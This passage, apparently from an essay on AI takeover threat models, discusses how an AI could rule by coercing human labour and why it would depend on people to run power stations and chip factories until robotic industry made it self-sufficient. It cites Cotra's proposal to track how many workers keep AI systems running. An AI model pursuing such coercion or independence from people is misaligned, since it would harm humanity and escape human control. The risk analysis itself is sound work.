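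Robots matter more after a takeover. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that AI could rule the world without robots by making people work for it, but would need people until it had its own industry. Cotra likewise treats self-sufficiency as necessary for AI to survive driving humanity extinct. As long as people run the power stations and repair the chip factories, they keep some bargaining power, because AI could not survive without them.

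An army's robotic share doesn't count the robots in mines, factories and power plants that could end this dependence. Cotra and Lee discuss a more relevant number, the people needed to keep the world's AI systems running. Cotra guesses that it is in the tens of millions today. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track the number over time, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough to keep the systems running.
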